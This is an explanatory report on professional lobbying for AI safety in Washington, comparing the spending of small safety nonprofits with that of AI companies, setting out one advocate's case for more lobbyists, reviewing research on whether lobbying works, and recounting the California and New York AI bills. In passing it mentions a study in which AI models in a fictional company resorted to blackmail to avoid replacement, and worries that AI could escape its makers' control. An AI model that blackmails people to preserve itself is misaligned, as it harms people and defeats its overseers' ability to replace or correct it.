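# Professional lobbying for AI safety and the AI industry's political spending

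## Who lobbies for AI safety in Washington, and how far does industry outspend them?

Professional lobbying for AI safety is paid work to persuade American lawmakers and officials to put binding rules on the most capable AI systems. Small nonprofits do most of it, and most of them appeared in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They argue that advanced AI could cause very large-scale harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its makers' control, and that competing companies will not guard against this unless the law requires it. The AI industry also lobbies, including companies that build or supply AI, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, and their investors. Much of the industry wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state AI laws (preemption). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is part of the industry but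 supports some regulation, which complicates any tally of the two sides.

The safety groups say that industry's budgets are far larger than theirs, and that they need their own professional lobbyists and election money. Federal lobbying leaves public records, so anyone can check the size of the gap to some extent.

### What lobbyists do and what they disclose

A lobbyist is paid to meet lawmakers, their aides and agency officials and try to influence their decisions. Much of the job is routine work, such as explaining a clause to an aide, supplying draft wording, finding a sponsor for an amendment, or learning early that a bill is about to move. Some lobbyists work in-house for the organisation they represent, and others work for firms that serve many clients.

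The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires both kinds of employer to report their lobbying every quarter. Roughly, a lobbyist is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on 20 July 2026, is an example of these disclosures. It is evidently Anthropic's, since it comes from San Francisco and lists "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy", the subject of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. It lists seven lobbyists, more than a dozen bills, and the offices they contacted, from the Senate to the Treasury, but does not show which side the filer took on any bill. Filers report their lobbying spending as a single good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000, with no breakdown by bill or subject.

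An organisation with in-house lobbyists reports its lobbying spending, including what it pays outside firms, and those firms report the same payments as income. For example, the firm Allegiance Strategies reported $30,000 of income in the second quarter of 2026 from the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI safety and biosecurity (U.S. Senate, 2026). If a client also files its own report, adding its spending to the firm's income counts those payments twice.

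These forms omit much of the effort to influence policy, including think-tank papers. They also omit lobbying in state capitals and most advertising aimed at voters, unless the filer opts for the tax code's broader definitions. The omission of state lobbying matters for AI because states have written most of the binding American AI law so far.

A nonprofit's tax status determines what political work it may do. A 501(c)(3), the ordinary American charity, takes tax-deductible gifts, may do only limited lobbying, and must stay out of election campaigns. If it chooses to have its lobbying limit set by a fixed formula, it may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, whatever its size. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction, and it need not name them. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections,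 as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate with them. It must name its donors, but a donor may be a 501(c)(4), which can hide the original source of the money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a case study of AI companies' political giving, calls election spending with its sources hidden in this way "dark money".

### Four safety groups

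The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a nonprofit that has since closed, lobbied Congress on catastrophic risks from AI without hiring outside firms. Legis1, a lobbying-report tracker, lists three lobbyists for CAIP, including Brian Waldrip, who had more than 16 years' experience in the House of Representatives. CAIP spent $77,591 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second, according to Legis1. The service's running totals for CAIP are inconsistent, but all are roughly half a million dollars since late 2023.

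Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a much bigger operation. Longterm Wiki's entry *Americans for Responsible Innovation* describes a 501(c)(4), founded in 2023, that tries to build support in both parties for AI safety legislation. Its president is the former congressman Brad Carson. Like a trade association, ARI hires former senior Senate staff. Its third-quarter 2024 report in the U.S. Senate (2024) database shows $230,000 of spending and two lobbyists: Douglass Calidas, once chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, once chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. ARI also pays outside firms. When it hired another in January 2026, Legis1 put ARI's spending since April 2024 at $2.81 million and listed $980,000 of business for the three firms it already had.

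Encode, which students founded in 2020, works on AI policy broadly, including safety and ethics. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists it as a 501(c)(4). Encode's in-house lobbying report of July 2025, also in the U.S. Senate (2025) database, lists $50,000 in expenses for the quarter. A separate Congress.wiki entry shows $90,000 over three filings by an outside firm, TheGroup DC.

The fourth group is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit. It is a 501(c)(4) that says it promotes policies to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect against AI-related threats to national security. It was small in 2023, with revenue of $718,870 and two employees, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits' tax filings. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* (2026) puts its 2025 lobbying spending at about $420,000, with $310,000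 spent in-house and $110,000 on the firm Michael Best. The site's own automated check marked that figure "unverifiable" because its source link led only to a blank search form. If the fund's in-house report already includes the firm's fees, as the rules require, the correct total is $310,000.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) made the complaint about money most plainly of the four. Its paper *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* grants that companies have legitimate interests to defend and useful knowledge to offer, but objects to companies lobbying against all mandatory safeguards with far more money than their opponents have. Its main example is OpenAI, which by CAIP's count spent $380,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.13 million in 2024.

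Those figures look wrong. *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and PowerMap (2026), a website on corporate influence, both give $260,000 for OpenAI's spending in 2023. PowerMap gives $1.76 million for 2024. On these numbers, the spending grew almost sevenfold in a year, whereas CAIP reported that it tripled, so CAIP's error, if it is one, made its own case look weaker.

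### Measuring the gap

In lobbying reports for the first quarter of 2025, CAIP disclosed spending $77,591. OpenAI spent $560,000 and Anthropic $360,000 in the same quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI therefore spent about seven times as much as CAIP, and Anthropic nearly five times as much.

CAIP was not the biggest safety group, so a fairer comparison would combine all four, though this takes some guesswork. ARI spent somewhere between $260,000 and $470,000 a quarter, depending on whether its $2.81 million total covers six or seven quarters and whether it counts outside firms twice. The CAIS Action Fund's 2025 figure works out to $80,000 to $105,000 a quarter. Adding the in-house spending that CAIP and Encode reported for the second quarter of 2025 brings the four groups' total to perhaps $460,000 to $700,000 in a typical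 quarter of that year. OpenAI averaged $700,000 a quarter over the first nine months of 2025, based on PowerMap's total.

The four safety groups' combined spending was not far below that of the most famous AI company, so "dwarf" fits only once the older technology companies are counted. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, also from DeepLearning.AI, cites Bloomberg's totals for 2025: $26.29 million for Meta, more than any other company in any industry, then $17.89 million for Amazon, $13.10 million for Alphabet (Google's parent), $9.36 million for Microsoft and $4.9 million for Nvidia. Together, the five companies spent nearly $18 million a quarter, or 25 to 40 times the estimate for the four safety groups.

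The AI developers have also increased their lobbying spending since then. The second-quarter figures in the table come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic's figure is Stan's joint total of $3.17 million minus OpenAI's share.

| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
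|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | about $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the latest available, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 review by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. That is 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million over the same months, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

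POGO's total may be too high. A 22% rise to $7.5 million implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But Stan puts OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $3.17 million and Nvidia below Anthropic, so the three spent at most a little over $5.1 million. Double counting of outside firms' fees could explain the difference of about $1 million, though that is a guess. Spending is trending upward even if POGO's total is too high.

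*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, is based on a search of House disclosure data for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres and autonomous vehicles. It found that 3,570 lobbyists had worked on these subjects in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2020. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of lobbyist-client pairings, a measure that counts a lobbyist with five clients five times. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

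### What the totals hide

None of these figures isolates spending for or against AI safety, and the problem is greatest for Meta. Axios notes that Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency in the second quarter of 2026. The disclosure form doesn't divide the money among these issues, so a ratio based on Meta's full $26 million in 2025 overstates the gap on AI by an unknown amount. If only a tenth of that money concerned AI, Meta would still have spent $2.6 million on it, about as much as all four safety groups together spent on lobbying in a year by the estimate above.

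The headcount has the same problem, since a lobbyist who mentions AI once in a year enters Public Citizen's total. Software and services companies made less than a third of the corporate hires, and the rest includes hires by hospitals, retailers and film studios. The American Hospital Association had 28 AI lobbyists in 2025, as many as Nvidia, and they seem unlikely to have spent much time on rules for the most advanced models. The 18% of pairings outside the corporate world is an equally poor measure of the safety side, since it includes unions and universities. On the other hand, Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a keyword search misses lobbying under vaguer labels such as "energy infrastructure".

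Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. The four safety groups' spending would be around 2% of that. The estimate is uncertain. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, cites a later Bloomberg Government analysis that puts the figure at $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% in a year. That implies $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the "record" $37.2 million that the earlier analysis gave for the last quarter of 2025, so the method must have changed. Under either version, safety groups account for a few percent of the spending at most.

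Only part of the roughly $2 million that Anthropic spent on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 should count as safety lobbying. Its July 2026 filing covers Pentagon procurement, export controls, energy and health care alongside AI oversight, and a company fighting to keep its government contracts would lobby on several of those whatever it thought about safety. Counting the full amount would multiply the four groups' estimated quarterly total by four or five and put it above OpenAI's spending. But assigning it all to the other side would also be wrong. POGO includes Anthropic in its combined total, though it acknowledges that company stances vary and that some companies favour more oversight.

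### Is the safety side well funded too?

Some in the industry reject the idea that the safety movement is outmatched. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025, has justified itself by citing a "vast force" of well-funded groups determined to slow AI down.

Some of the money behind the safety groups comes from very rich people. Longterm Wiki lists the Open Philanthropy network of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, among ARI's backers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long made grants for work on AI risk. Grants for research and fellowships also build influence, and a fellowship that places an AI specialist in a Senate office may well do more than a quarter's worth of meetings. Lobbying reports don't capture this influence, and foundations file nothing comparable each quarter, so this part of the "vast force"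 is hard to measure.

The Open Philanthropy Action Fund's direct lobbying looks modest. Legis1 lists two reports for the fund in the second quarter of 2026, each for $110,000 and each through the firm Kyle House Group. Neither report gives a subject. Even if the two sums are separate and all of the work concerned AI, the $220,000 total is less than a fifth of what OpenAI spent that quarter.

The industry's reply has become more plausible for election spending. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that backs AI safety and has three allied super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That gift is about seven times what ARI had spent on lobbying in total by January 2026. By October, Hashim and Irwin had described AI safety PACs as a major funding force in the midterms in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs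 gain ground* (2026), and Curi had reached much the same view in *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

Some political money was already supporting AI regulation when Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that same month that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million in political giving by AI companies, executives and investors for the 2026 midterms includes money from Anthropic, some of which went to electing candidates who want AI regulation.

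## Why do advocates want more professional lobbyists, and what would they cost?

The fullest case for hiring more lobbyists comes from Jason Green-Lowe, a former product-safety lawyer who ran CAIP. He wrote *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a sequence of seven forum posts, while CAIP was running out of money, and the first post was an appeal for donations. He agrees that companies outspend the safety movement, but his main complaint is that the movement pays too many people to study AI policy and too few to advocate for it.

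### Why good ideas don't spread by themselves

Green-Lowe argues that AI companies welcome technical safety research when it gives them a cheap way to make AI follow instructions more reliably, because they want that too. They have no such reason to welcome a rule that forces them to delay a profitable model, since a company keeps most of the gains from an early release while the public bears most of the risk. Everyone involved already understands this, he says, so another paper explaining it won't change what companies do. Their incentives have to change, and he thinks only Congress is strong enough to make that change last.

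He puts the value of the movement's policy work at roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, even an excellent idea achieves almost nothing. He doesn't draw out some of the formula's other consequences. If Q and P each grow in proportion to the number of people working on them, a fixed workforce achieves most when it splits evenly, so the formula alone gives no reason to have more advocates than researchers. Q can also be negative if a policy is harmful, in which case better lobbying makes things worse, as some of his critics worry.

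Advocates have to compete for the attention of congressional staff even when nobody opposes their policy. Green-Lowe imagines a congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six fields, such as health care, energy and technology, which leaves 500 hours for each. If technology includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if people are pushing 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour a year. Interruptions cut that to perhaps 20 or 30 minutes of real thought, which is little time for an aide who recently graduated in politics and has never written code.

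These numbers are illustrative, and no aide divides time evenly. A bill heading for a vote can take up weeks, while most proposals get no time at all. This supports his argument, because a lobbyist's job is to move a proposal from being ignored to getting that kind of attention. CAIP aimed for a half-hour meeting every quarter with the aides who handled AI, or two hours a year, which is double what an even split would allow.

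His findings from those meetings are better evidence than the arithmetic. Some offices lacked basic information that could be supplied without new research. In December 2024, at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

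### Counting researchers and advocates

In May 2025, Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and sorted people mostly by job title, so a "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He left out technical researchers, government employees, most academics, and anyone who wants to leave decisions about AI entirely to individual companies.

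Outsiders can't easily check the count, because he didn't publish the list. He said some organisations prefer to keep a low profile, and offered to share the list privately with people who had a specific concern. The ratio also depends on whom he counted and how he classified them. He excluded CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Counting the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI progress, as researchers would raise it to 4.

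Counting people by job title is a bigger weakness. CAIP's policy team wrote reports that aides received at its briefings, yet a count by title might well class them as researchers. To allow for this, Green-Lowe assumes that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional. He still gets a ratio of almost three to one.

Green-Lowe thinks the ratio should be reversed, with more advocates than researchers, because research supports advocacy and a support team should be smaller than the team it serves. On a building site with 1,000 workers, a full-time surveyor is worth the wages because a better layout helps all of them, but on a site with two workers it would be silly for one of them to survey full-time. In his scheme, lawmakers and regulators do the core work. Advocates are one step removed from it, people who draft bills are two, commentary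 on other people's proposals is three, and general papers about AI risk are four. He expects that, with fewer than 60 advocates, most of that research won't reach a lawmaker.

The analogy is weaker than it looks because a survey helps one building site, while any number of people can use a research finding, including journalists and aides who never meet an advocate. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, broadly agrees with Green-Lowe. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) calls for at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. Yet in all his presentations to policymakers, Segerie uses a study in which AI models in a fictional company sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. Green-Lowe didn't count technical research like this, but the example shows how much an advocate can depend on a good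 result.

Segerie also wants research on which arguments persuade officials, and research that might prove his own strategy wrong. The second kind tests advocates' work rather than supporting it. It could show that a law they are asking for is harmful, which they wouldn't find out by holding more meetings.

A better reason to move people out of research is that a policy proposal from 2023 can still be used in 2026, while an aide who learned about AI risk in 2023 may well have changed jobs. Green-Lowe lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had turned into detailed bills or taken to Congress.

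### What CAIP did with its money

CAIP's government relations staff had spent a decade or more in or around Congress. One had advised Representative Anna Eshoo of Silicon Valley on technology policy, and another had been legislative director to a Florida Republican. They needed support from other staff because congressional offices kept asking which part of the public CAIP represented and what other interest groups thought of its proposals, and CAIP lost credibility when nobody had the job of finding out. So it also paid for policy analysts, a community organiser and press staff.

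CAIP's team held eight briefings on Capitol Hill, which reached more than 150 aides. The briefings often paired AI with a subject the aides already followed, such as education. The team also ran happy hours for aides it wouldn't otherwise have met. In February 2025, it brought 14 university teams to Washington to demonstrate AI risks, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at the exhibits. CAIP planned to bring hundreds of volunteers that autumn, but ran out of money first.

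CAIP also had a complete bill to offer, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The bill would have required outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. It also covered legal liability, large purchases of AI chips, and emergency powers to stop a system that was causing a catastrophe.

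CAIP, which averaged about six full-time staff, had held 406 congressional meetings by May 2025, less than two years after its launch. Green-Lowe writes that it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. It probably met a smaller group that often, since 406 meetings is a little over 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members, plus committee staff.

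Green-Lowe says three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but he won't name them because that would break Washington etiquette. None of those bills passed, and neither did CAIP's own. In 2024, CAIP was the only listed endorser of a bill to spend $5 million on ways for DNA-synthesis companies to check their customers. Green-Lowe takes that as a sign of how few groups were doing this work, which seems right, since endorsing a bill takes almost no effort.

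He doesn't think the lack of laws proves much. Congress acts in bursts, often after a disaster, and he wanted to have a drafted plan and trusted contacts ready when it did. He believes the movement missed one such moment in spring 2023, when warnings from AI scientists and executives alarmed Congress and safety advocates had no bill ready. His argument is plausible, but it makes a lobbying group very hard to judge before a crisis, because a donor can't tell whether 406 meetings helped prepare for a future law.

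Income at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) fell by more than half in 2025, and the group stopped most of its work that June. It laid off most of its staff and kept a small reserve, which pays for confidential reviews of important federal bills and some support for a grassroots network.

### The price of a lobbying team

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) says it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart. At that rate, the $7.5 million that POGO counted for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 would fund about 16 groups like CAIP for the same three months.

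This comparison understates the gap, because CAIP's budget covered much more than lobbying. In early 2025, CAIP was spending about $400,000 a quarter, but it reported only $77,591 of that as lobbying. The rest paid for work such as analysis, events and press. The companies' $7.5 million excludes most spending of that kind. On reported lobbying alone, the three companies spent almost 100 times as much as CAIP had. Green-Lowe guesses that the full cost of influencing policy is three to ten times the disclosed figures, and CAIP's total spending was about five times what it disclosed.

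CAIP's minimum budget of $1.6 million a year for ten people comes to $160,000 each, including overheads. At that rate, hiring enough extra advocates to match the 202.5 researchers would cost about $23 million a year, slightly less than Meta alone reported spending on lobbying in 2025. The cost would probably be higher, since CAIP paid well below market rates. Experienced lobbyists with families and mortgages are also reluctant to join a group with only six months of funding, so Green-Lowe wants donors to commit for several years.

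Outside firms are much cheaper. The American Security Fund's payments to Allegiance Strategies of $30,000 a quarter come to $10,000 a month, a fifteenth of what CAIP would need. But an outside firm may also represent AI companies. One commenter on Green-Lowe's posts pointed out that in 2024 several lobbyists from one firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

The commenter saw the overlap as a reason not to think of lobbying as a fight between two camps, and did not allege a conflict of interest. Amazon's lobbyists had helped with some of the commenter's projects for free. Green-Lowe replied that if companies are paying lobbyists to work against AI safety, advocates are in conflict with them, however friendly they may be. Sharing a firm with OpenAI might give a small group access it couldn't otherwise afford, but it would be less useful for a bill that OpenAI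 wanted to stop.

### Was it too early to lobby?

Some people in the movement thought it should decide which policies it wanted before advocating for them. In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that there was no consensus on how best to respond to AI. By 2023, he tentatively supported some policies. Green-Lowe thinks this caution was outdated by 2025. He argues that people don't need to know when superintelligence will arrive to see that some outside check on billion-dollar models is better than none.

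He estimates that CAIP's policies would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. He weighs those costs against a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if each life is valued at $1 million.

That estimate depends almost entirely on the 0.1% figure, which sceptics dispute. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, or that audits wouldn't prevent one, will calculate a much smaller benefit, and perhaps a net loss if a bad law proves hard to repeal. Segerie attributes roughly this view to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who takes superintelligence fairly seriously but expects hasty rules to lock in mistakes. Segerie thinks the two disagree mainly about how likely disaster is. More research might settle that question.

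Another worry is that losing early makes later wins harder. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to require safety precautions for the largest AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The policy writer Anton Leicht warned that politicians elsewhere might take this as a sign that the case for such laws was weak. Green-Lowe answers that people who warn of catastrophe for years and never propose a law look insincere. He also thinks the opposition would have formed anyway. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and at least one would notice an AI safety bill during the months it takes to pass Congress.

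He is surely right that nobody could sneak such a bill through, but that doesn't mean the amount of opposition is fixed. Leading the Future has justified its existence by pointing to well-funded safety groups. Even if that's partly an excuse, companies and investors choose how much to spend on fighting regulation, and an early campaign could lead them to spend more.

His stronger argument is that lobbying takes time, because advocates learn by doing it and need years to build contacts. He estimated that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 might not produce working regulations until October 2027, and that a movement starting from scratch would need until about 2030.

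Events may persuade politicians of some AI risks without more lobbying. Segerie reports that about 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, so awareness kept rising after CAIP closed. He concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, may have done more to alert politicians to cyber risks than every advocacy group combined. But the officials he met were mostly concerned only about hacking. Some asked whether Mythos was just hype, and few asked about loss of control. His experience is mainly European, so American officials may have reacted differently.

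### Why funders turned CAIP down

Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several other funders declined to support CAIP in 2025. Green-Lowe suspects that they favour research because most of their staff have research backgrounds. He counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 political experts among the grantmaking staff at five large AI safety funders, treating people with some political experience as fractions. He also objects that funders don't score applications against detailed written criteria. Such staffing could bias funders towards research, but the figures don't show that this is why they declined to support CAIP.

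The funders' letters, which Green-Lowe published, suggest that CAIP lost out on grants mainly to other policy groups. Open Philanthropy praised its policy ideas but wrote that "we still have doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes" and judged its lobbying record too weak. It added that its bar for 501(c)(4)s was especially high because of their sensitivity and tax treatment. Longview wrote that it had found more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. A grant recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed CAIP before, gave a similar reason. Green-Lowe had to plan a budget, and he reasonably objects that none of them said how many meetings or edited bills would have been enough.

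A former CAIP employee has since acknowledged that the organization hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs, and lost two founding members early amid disagreements about strategy. A commenter on the fundraising appeal warned small donors to be careful with a group that all the major funders had passed over, because funders often know things they won't say publicly.

Open Philanthropy gave ARI $3 million in August 2024, so it had no blanket objection to lobbying. But ARI backs more moderate bills than CAIP did. Open Philanthropy may have thought ARI was better at lobbying, or it may have preferred a less ambitious message. The letter doesn't make clear which.

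The tax rules also favour research over lobbying. In 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) saves nothing. Many foundations and donor-advised funds avoid 501(c)(4)s or can't give to them. The former CAIP employee roughly estimates that direct advocacy gets about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of all AI safety funding, though the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

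Priorities showed some signs of changing in 2026, when AI safety leaders ranked advocacy, policy and governance highest in a February survey cited by Segerie. It's less clear that hiring has followed. Segerie was still using Green-Lowe's 2025 ratio that summer, and he reports that the field has many training programmes for researchers but none for lobbyists. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, lists 158 AI grants for 2025, and the policy organisations that outsiders have identified among that year's recipients all appear to be 501(c)(3)s. One British lobbyist with five or six years' experience wrote in 2026 that they had seen only one or two openings in six months to a year of looking for a job in AI safety.

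## Does the side that spends more get its way on AI law?

Green-Lowe's case for more lobbyists holds only if lobbying changes what lawmakers do. Political scientists have studied this effect for decades and often find it weaker than the public expects. If money rarely decides policy, the spending gap matters less than safety groups say, and donors would gain little by closing it.

### What studies of lobbying have found

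The broadest test is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues took 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002 and followed each for about four years. To avoid studying only famous issues, they drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, with busier ones more likely to be picked, and asked a lobbyist at each what they had worked on most recently. They sorted everyone involved into 214 "sides", each with a shared goal, and added up each side's money, members and allies.

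The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more to election campaigns did so on 47%. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, according to Baumgartner and colleagues' synopsis of their book. Most lobbying for change failed, and after four years policy was unchanged on about six issues in ten.

Money mattered so little partly because rich groups usually faced other rich groups. One side was much richer on only 19 issues. On seven of those, the richer side was defending existing policy, and it won six. On the other twelve, the richer side wanted change, but it got some change on only five, not far above the rate for all issues.

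In the book's statistical model, defending a policy is also much easier than changing one. A side defending an existing policy had a 76% chance of keeping it for two years if it was poorly funded relative to its opponents (at the 20th percentile), and a 94% chance if it was well funded (at the 80th). For a side seeking change, the same difference in resources raised the chance of getting at least some of what it wanted from 17% to 32%. A poorly funded side can therefore usually block a new law, but would probably fail to pass one even if it raised more money.

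It's not obvious whether AI is one of the rare lopsided fights. The five largest technology companies spent 25 to 40 times as much as the four safety groups in 2025, but Baumgartner and colleagues compare whole sides, and small groups often have bigger allies. In a dispute over cheap AIDS drugs for Africa, the activist group ACT UP, which said it had no paid staff, faced the drug industry's main trade association. The gap was much smaller once the researchers counted ACT UP's allies.

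The book also warns that existing policy may already reflect earlier lobbying. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, so companies that want light federal regulation already have most of what they want. State AI laws are the exception, and the companies are seeking federal preemption to override them.

Lobbying can be worthwhile even when its effects are small. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. Because lobbying reports give only totals, Kang built a model in which industry groups spend more on a policy until the extra spending stops paying for itself. In the model, a group with no opponents would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points. The average policy was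 worth more than $500 million to a group, so those 1.2 points were worth about $6 million. Kang estimates that the average return on lobbying was 137% to 152%.

By that estimate, the $2.81 million that ARI had spent on lobbying by January 2026 would change one bill's chances by about one percentage point, though AI bills may differ from energy bills. An energy company can pay for next year's lobbying out of its profits from a favourable law, whereas a nonprofit has to ask its donors for more money. Someone who accepts Green-Lowe's estimate of the benefits would still consider one percentage point well worth the money. For a group that only wants to block bills, it is more useful to know that 92% of the policies failed. The model doesn't treat environmental groups as players, so it doesn't directly estimate what a public-interest group gets for its money.

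Some evidence from climate policy suggests that lobbying against a law also works better than lobbying for one. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes an analysis of the failed 2009 climate bill, in which lobbying was significantly more effective when it came from companies that expected to lose money.

Money may also buy access to lawmakers. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes a 2013 experiment run with a liberal group that was asking 191 House offices to meet its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the group's members at these meetings had given to political campaigns, but a random third of the emails called them "donors" and the rest called them "constituents". The member of Congress or chief of staff met 12.5% of the groups described as donors and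 2.4% of the others.

Those percentages come from eight meetings out of 64 requests and three out of 127, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Kalla and Broockman also say their results show little about policy, since only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how cities in five states handled public-records requests and found no evidence of special treatment for donors. City staff have less reason than politicians to care about donations, so the two results don't really conflict.

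Access is most useful to a side that wants a new law, because that side needs a senior politician to spend time on its bill. Safety groups with wealthy supporters could benefit from access as much as companies do. A side that wants to block a bill needs fewer allies, sometimes only one well-placed official.

### California's veto and its second attempt

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and its official sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Its supporters included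 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk.

California's lobbying reports don't divide a company's spending among bills, so nobody can say exactly what the campaign cost. The companies certainly had more money, but they lost in the legislature, which passed the bill by a wide margin. After that, they only had to persuade Governor Newsom. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor would worry about losing those companies even if they had no lobbyists, so the veto is weak evidence that lobbying money works.

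Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 Wiener used their report to shape a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits before passing it. Encode was again a sponsor. Anthropic endorsed the bill, so this time the AI industry was divided. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

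Encode had about three full-time staff at the time. That August, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit brought by Musk. The subpoena demanded Calvin's private messages about SB 53, among other things. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. OpenAI replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and it wanted to know whether Musk was funding the group. Whatever the motive, answering a legal demand like this takes up a far larger share of a tiny organisation's time than of OpenAI's, and lobbying reports don't record that time.

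SB 53 is the best example of a small budget helping to pass a law. But Encode had the support of an experienced senator and a major AI company, and the governor had promised to return to the subject. Encode also got much less than it had asked for a year earlier.

### How New York's bill shrank

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path in a single year. The legislature passed it by large majorities in June 2025, despite opposition from technology trade groups and investors. It would have banned the release of any advanced model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's two authors, later ran for Congress, and Leading the Future spent heavily on the race.

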